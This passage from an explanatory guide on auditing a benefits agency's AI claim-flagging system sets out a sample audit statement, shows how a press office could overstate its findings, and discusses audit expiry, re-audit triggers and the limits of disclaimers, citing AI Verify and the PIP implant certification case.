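| Criteria | Payment continues until an official decides. The agency can stop the system within 15 minutes. Officials dismiss at least 90% of mistaken flags in a test. The agency approves every change to the flagging threshold. |
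| Type of conclusion | Findings only. The auditor gives no opinion on the system as a whole. |
| Evidence seen | The case log and payment records for 60 claims, which the auditor drew at random from 6,000. The record of a shutdown drill. Results from 160 test claims, 64 of them with mistaken flags. The list of administrator accounts. |
| Evidence refused | The company withheld its error rates by neighbourhood, citing confidentiality. |
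| Findings: met | Payment continued until an official decided in all 60 claims, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. The operations manager stopped the system in six minutes on 12 May. |
| Findings: not met | Officials dismissed 48 of the 64 mistaken flags, or 75%. The company changed the threshold once without the agency's approval. |
| Exclusions | Faulty claims that the system didn't flag. Differences between neighbourhoods. Compliance with any law. The agency's tool for sorting post. |
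| Expiry | 30 September 2027, unless one of the events below happens first. |
| Events that require a new audit | A new software version. A new flagging threshold. Any use other than choosing claims for review. Self-employed people making 10% or more of claims. The departure of two or more of the four officials. |

The statement should appear with the disclosure of who chose and paid the auditor, and it should give the reason for the 90% criterion.

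The entries on refused evidence and exclusions belong on the first page. If they were in an appendix, a claimant in a neighbourhood with many flags might assume the auditor had checked for unfair treatment there.

### How the same audit could become misleading

Suppose the agency's press office turns this result into one sentence for the website, with the unsupported words in bold here:

"**Our AI** **is** **independently** **certified** **safe** and **fully compliant**, with **guaranteed** human oversight."

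| Words | Why the audit doesn't support them |
|---|---|
| Our AI | The audit covered one version of one system and left out the tool for sorting post. |
| is | The findings are about April to September 2026. The software or the staff may have changed since. |
| independently | The agency chose and paid the auditor, and an assistant at the firm owns shares in the software company. |
| certified | Nobody issued a certificate. Even an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cover a management system and not this software. |
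| safe | The officials missed a quarter of the mistaken flags, and nobody has shown that the system is acceptably safe in use. |
| fully compliant | The audit excluded compliance with the law, and the agency failed two of the auditor's four criteria. |
| guaranteed | A sample of 60 claims can't guarantee what happened in the other 5,940, or what will happen next month. |

Only "human oversight" can stay, and it needs a description of what the officials do. The agency could truthfully write: "An auditor we paid examined how officials reviewed flagged claims from April to September 2026. In all 60 claims checked, payments continued until an official made a decision, but in a test, officials missed a quarter of the mistaken flags. Read the full result."

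A true sentence can also mislead. "An outside firm has audited our flagging system" is accurate, but many readers would assume the system passed. The agency should therefore state the result wherever it mentions the audit.

### Expiry and new audits

An expiry date catches slow changes that nobody reports, such as officials becoming less careful, while a list of events that trigger a review catches sudden ones. The AI Verify Foundation suggests using either kind of trigger, for example reviewing every two years, or when there is new data or outside circumstances change. Canada's Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often when the system affects many people, its environment changes quickly or it is in one of the two highest levels.

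None of this produces an exact interval, but an agency can start by estimating how much harm a fault might do before the next check. At the benefits agency, officials wrongly uphold about 100 flags a month, so a fault of that size would affect 1,200 claims in a year. A yearly audit alone seems too infrequent. The agency could keep the full audit yearly and repeat the planted-error test every three months until officials meet the criterion.

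After some events, the auditor needs to repeat only part of the audit. If the threshold changes, for example, the auditor could just repeat the planted-error test and recalculate the time per claim. The shutdown drill would still be good evidence if the controls and permissions hadn't changed. A new use of the system, such as stopping payments automatically, would need a full audit because the original criteria assumed that an official would decide before a payment was stopped.

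The agency's contract should require the company to notify the agency before changing the software or the threshold. One named person at the agency should be responsible for marking the old result as expired. The agency should leave the expired statement online with its new status.

### Whether disclaimers prevent misuse

When Singapore launched the AI Verify pilot in 2022, the framework did not guarantee that a tested system would be "free from risks or biases" or "completely safe", according to *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. But the AI Verify Foundation's current web page invites companies to "Show Your AI Is Responsible, Safe, and Aligned with Global Standards".

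The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can show evidence of safety without guaranteeing it. But a customer who sees "tested with AI Verify" in an advertisement may never read the announcement. The 2025 version of the framework ends with another disclaimer, in which its publishers decline responsibility for losses from relying on it. This may protect the publishers in court, but it does little to help a customer understand what a company's completed form covers.

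A certificate can suggest more checking than the certifier did, as a scandal over breast implants shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants with the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier had made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

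TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deliberately deceived it and that testing the implants was not its job. The court agreed that EU law imposed no general duty to inspect the devices or visit unannounced, although a certifier had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A patient who saw the mark couldn't tell that nobody had tested the silicone. A disclaimer in the certification file would not have reached her or stopped the manufacturer's fraud.

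Disclaimers work better when readers can't avoid them. "Findings from 60 claims, April to September 2026" includes its own limits, and a press office would have to remove words to make it misleading. The auditor's contract could also require the agency to publish the full statement, get the auditor's approval for any summary, and let the auditor publish a correction if the agency misquotes the result. A public register holding the original statement would be a useful backup in case a paid auditor hesitates to publish one.
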